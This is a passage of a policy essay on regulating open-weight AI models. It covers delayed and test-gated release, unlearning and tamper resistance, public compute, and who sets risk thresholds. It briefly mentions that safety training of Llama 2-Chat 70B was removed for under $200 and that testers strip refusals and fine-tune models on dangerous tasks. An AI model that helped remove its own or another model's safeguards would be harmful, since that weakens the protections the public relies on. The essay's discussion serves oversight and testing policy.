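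Delays can also become permanent. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A promise to publish "when it is safe" may therefore never be fulfilled. A law could set a default delay of, say, nine months, and let a regulator extend it for a limited time if the regulator published its reasons. People would then get every benefit of open weights except access to the newest abilities.

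### Release tied to test results

A rule that ties release to test results needs four steps:

1. A law or a regulator defines which models need a test.
2. The developer gives the tester the model for a fixed period before release.
3. The tester measures its dangerous abilities and how well its safeguards work.
4. Somebody decides whether the developer may publish the weights, may only host the model, or must hold it back.

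Anyone testing an open-weight model has to examine the versions attackers would make as well as the one the developer submits. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, and conclude that a test of the original provides little information about its modified copies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* uses the same fact to argue against testing, since a federal test could be out of date within days and still give users a "misleading government-approved glow".

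Testing a model only as published can miss dangers that appear once people modify it. A tester can also remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, connect it to hacking tools and report the worst result. This covers the easy changes that most attackers would make. It cannot cover tools that don't exist yet, so the pass mark should leave a margin.

The tester's capacity also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model but cannot block any, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. This restrains developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with its evaluations. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. But if a missed deadline blocked release, the government could stop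 any model by underfunding CAISI.

Sexton compares testing by CAISI, a government body, with testing by licensed private auditors. CAISI could see classified information more easily, but it is part of the executive branch, and a president could use it against a company he disliked. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the laboratories would pay them and might look for a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether a model should be released.

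Whether American testing covers open weights is a separate dispute. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's secret review framework apparently excludes them. He argues that open-weight models should face the same review as closed ones, and that any that fail should be banned. He expects model-sharing sites and cloud companies to enforce the ban, though the ban would achieve far more if models were tested before publication. For foreign models, he suggests making the review a condition of access to the American market, which he thinks would also give the United States something to offer China in talks on AI safety.

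### Training dangerous abilities out of published weights

A developer could in principle publish a capable model that lacks a particular dangerous ability. Users would keep the privacy, low prices and freedom to adapt the model that open models offer, and attackers would gain little. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, and that it will otherwise cede the field to China.

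Refusals are not enough, because users can remove them. *Beyond the Binary* adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident through ordinary fine-tuning. Several other methods aim deeper:

- Filtering cuts dangerous material before training, as Moonshot says it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Unlearning is further training that tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.
- Tamper resistance, as in a method called TAR, builds in safeguards that are meant to survive later fine-tuning.
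- Deep-Lock might encrypt the weights so that only people with a key can modify the model.
- Modular training confines a skill to a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published file.

All of these are at an early stage. *Beyond the Binary* says it is still unclear whether unlearning can withstand an attacker who retrains the model. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called modular training promising and cited the company's research with the firm AE Studio. Encryption also lets whoever holds the key decide who may adapt the model, so the developer regains much of the control that open weights are supposed to remove.

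A good measure of these methods is how much an attacker must spend to restore the missing ability. If it costs $200, the protection is worth very little. If it takes a team of virologists and millions of dollars in computing, the few groups that could do this probably did not need the model. The tester should also check whether the model can do the dangerous task when given the missing knowledge in a document.

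Removing dangerous knowledge from models probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. Few users need a model that knows how to make a virus more infectious, but hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming. A government that can order developers to remove knowledge of pathogens could also order them to remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. The list of abilities to remove should therefore be public and open to challenge in court.

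### Public computing power and publicly built models

Governments can also widen access by paying for it. A legislature could fund a computing centre where universities, small firms and charities run published models cheaply. This would help people who cannot afford eight-chip servers, and it would not add much risk because the centre could watch for misuse as any other host does. The legislature could also pay a public body to train a model and publish it.

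The US government's National Science Foundation and Nvidia have committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI for scientific research, according to *Build an American Third-Path for AI*. The essay welcomes this and several private open-weight projects, but argues that together they lack an accountable owner and a predictable release schedule. Companies that build on open models need to know whether another will be released next year.

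Public models can more plausibly be called democratically controlled than private ones, because legislators vote on the budget, can set conditions for release and can lose their seats if the public objects. However, legislators may cut the budget, and a model that falls two years behind will attract few users. Officials might steer computing time to their allies or shape the model's answers about themselves. A public computing centre gives users no privacy from the state, so it cannot replace a local model for anyone who fears the government. Attackers can use dangerous weights as easily when a public body publishes them as when a company does, so public models need the same tests as private ones.

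### Three proposals compared

Three recent proposals combine these arrangements in different ways. *Beyond the Binary*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommends tiers of access. Amodei wants mandatory testing. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes giving laboratories a legal benefit in return for publishing weights.

| Question | *Beyond the Binary* | Amodei, for Anthropic | Manhattan Institute |
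|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Advanced open-weight models | All sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Capable models from laboratories that claim the benefit |
| Who sets the standard? | Mainly AI safety institutes | Not stated | Independent evaluators would assess the risks |
| What if a model passes? | Open release | Release | Open release on a regular schedule |
| What if it fails? | Approved downloads, a sandbox or no release | Not stated | No open release until it passes |
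| Why would developers comply? | Shared standards, and perhaps later a law | A legal duty | Protection from antitrust law |

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access that would leave most models open. A model above a danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to approved researchers, and a model that would be unsafe at any tier would stay private. The paper acknowledges that future models may be unsafe at every tier, and most of the world would then have no access to them. It appeared in February 2026, but its text dates from July 2025, before the strongest open-weight models were released.

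The proposal argues for common standards because companies now apply very different ones. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the scores do not show that R1 was dangerous, but nobody was required to check. Relying on AI safety institutes may not produce common standards, since the proposal notes that Britain's institute concentrates on frontier models and Singapore's on applications. Unless the institutes agree, a developer could publish from whichever country has the most lenient rules.

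Amodei's plan would test models for cyber and biological risks and for alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). It would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. He argues for testing whether open models are more dangerous instead of assuming that they are. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

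Critics doubt that the rule would be neutral in practice. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies. The Washington Examiner expects mandatory testing to become a licensing system with months of legal costs that small developers could not afford. Mishcon de Reya thinks that exempting less capable models is the right answer to this objection, but that AI laboratories should not set the threshold for exemption alone.

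The cost of testing is a greater burden on small projects. A $2 million test adds 2% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 40% to the cost of one that took $5 million. Exempting weak models solves this for their developers, but not for a small team that makes a very capable model cheaply. The fee could rise with the developer's revenue, or the state could pay it. Testing also doesn't have to take months, as AISI and CAISI's quick assessment of Kimi K3 showed.

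A testing rule can also become a ban if open models can't reach its pass mark. If the rule requires safeguards that stop 99% of attempts at misuse, a closed model can pass with the help of its host's classifier, much as it could have under SB 1047. An open model with the same hacking ability fails, and its developer can make it pass only by removing that ability. The rule sets the same standard for both models, but in effect it forbids open weights above a certain level of ability. Techdirt's charge that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open models good is strongest against a rule like this.

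Such a rule may still be right if the ability is dangerous enough, because the difference between the two models is real. But its supporters should acknowledge publicly that it would stop some models from ever being open, and let legislators debate that. They should also apply the rule to marginal risk, so that it does not block a model no more dangerous than those already in circulation.

The Manhattan Institute proposes attaching a condition to an antitrust safe harbour that the laboratories have requested from Congress. American antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade, and the laboratories want this protection from liability so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. A laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule,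 after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Of the three plans, only this one would push closed developers to publish more.

The trade is worthwhile only if the laboratories need the protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Lawfare gives a possible example of such deterrence from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only those already on the market, perhaps because sharing unreleased ones would have drawn regulators' attention. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. If that is right, the public would get open weights in exchange for letting the largest laboratories coordinate, which could raise prices for everyone else.

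A laboratory could also decline the offer. It would lose customers every year by publishing a capable model, while the protection might matter only occasionally, so the laboratories with the best closed models have the weakest reason to accept. A laboratory that accepted might publish models just good enough to count as "capable". Congress could require each release to be no more than, say, nine months behind the laboratory's best hosted model on agreed tests, but the stricter the condition, the fewer laboratories would sign up. The plan would also not address a dangerous model from a developer outside the scheme, so it would need to be combined with a testing rule like Amodei's.

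### Who would set the thresholds

Each of these plans needs a line between models that developers may publish and models that they may not. Toh and Jain consider three options for who should draw it. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their work. Regulators have more authority but are slow and rely on crude measures such as computing power. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, which they compare to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the publisher of technical standards for how computers communicate. That comparison understates the political problem, because internet standards mostly make machines compatible, while access tiers determine whether a university in Chile, for example, may have a model at all.

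Voters have no more control over an independent standards body than over a developer's safety team. They have more control over a minister, but a minister who sets the risk threshold alone can move it to favour or punish a particular company. One way to reduce both problems is for elected legislators to set the threshold in a public vote and for specialists to decide which test results exceed it. This is in line with Seger's view that the question for the public is how much risk is acceptable.

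A statute might, for example, prohibit publishing weights that would enable people without laboratory training to make a listed pathogen. A testing institute would then design the experiments, publish as much of its method as it safely could, and report the results. An independent reviewer with security clearance could examine the unpublished parts of the method. A developer that disagreed could go to court, and a competitor or a patients' group could challenge a decision to allow a release.

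The two roles will always overlap, because an institute makes a value judgement when it sets a cautious pass mark, and legislators make a technical one when they name a specific test. The legislature should therefore be able to overrule the institute, but only by a recorded vote, so that voters know whom to blame. The limit should also expire after two or three years unless legislators renew it, because the defences and the models that people can already download will have changed by then.
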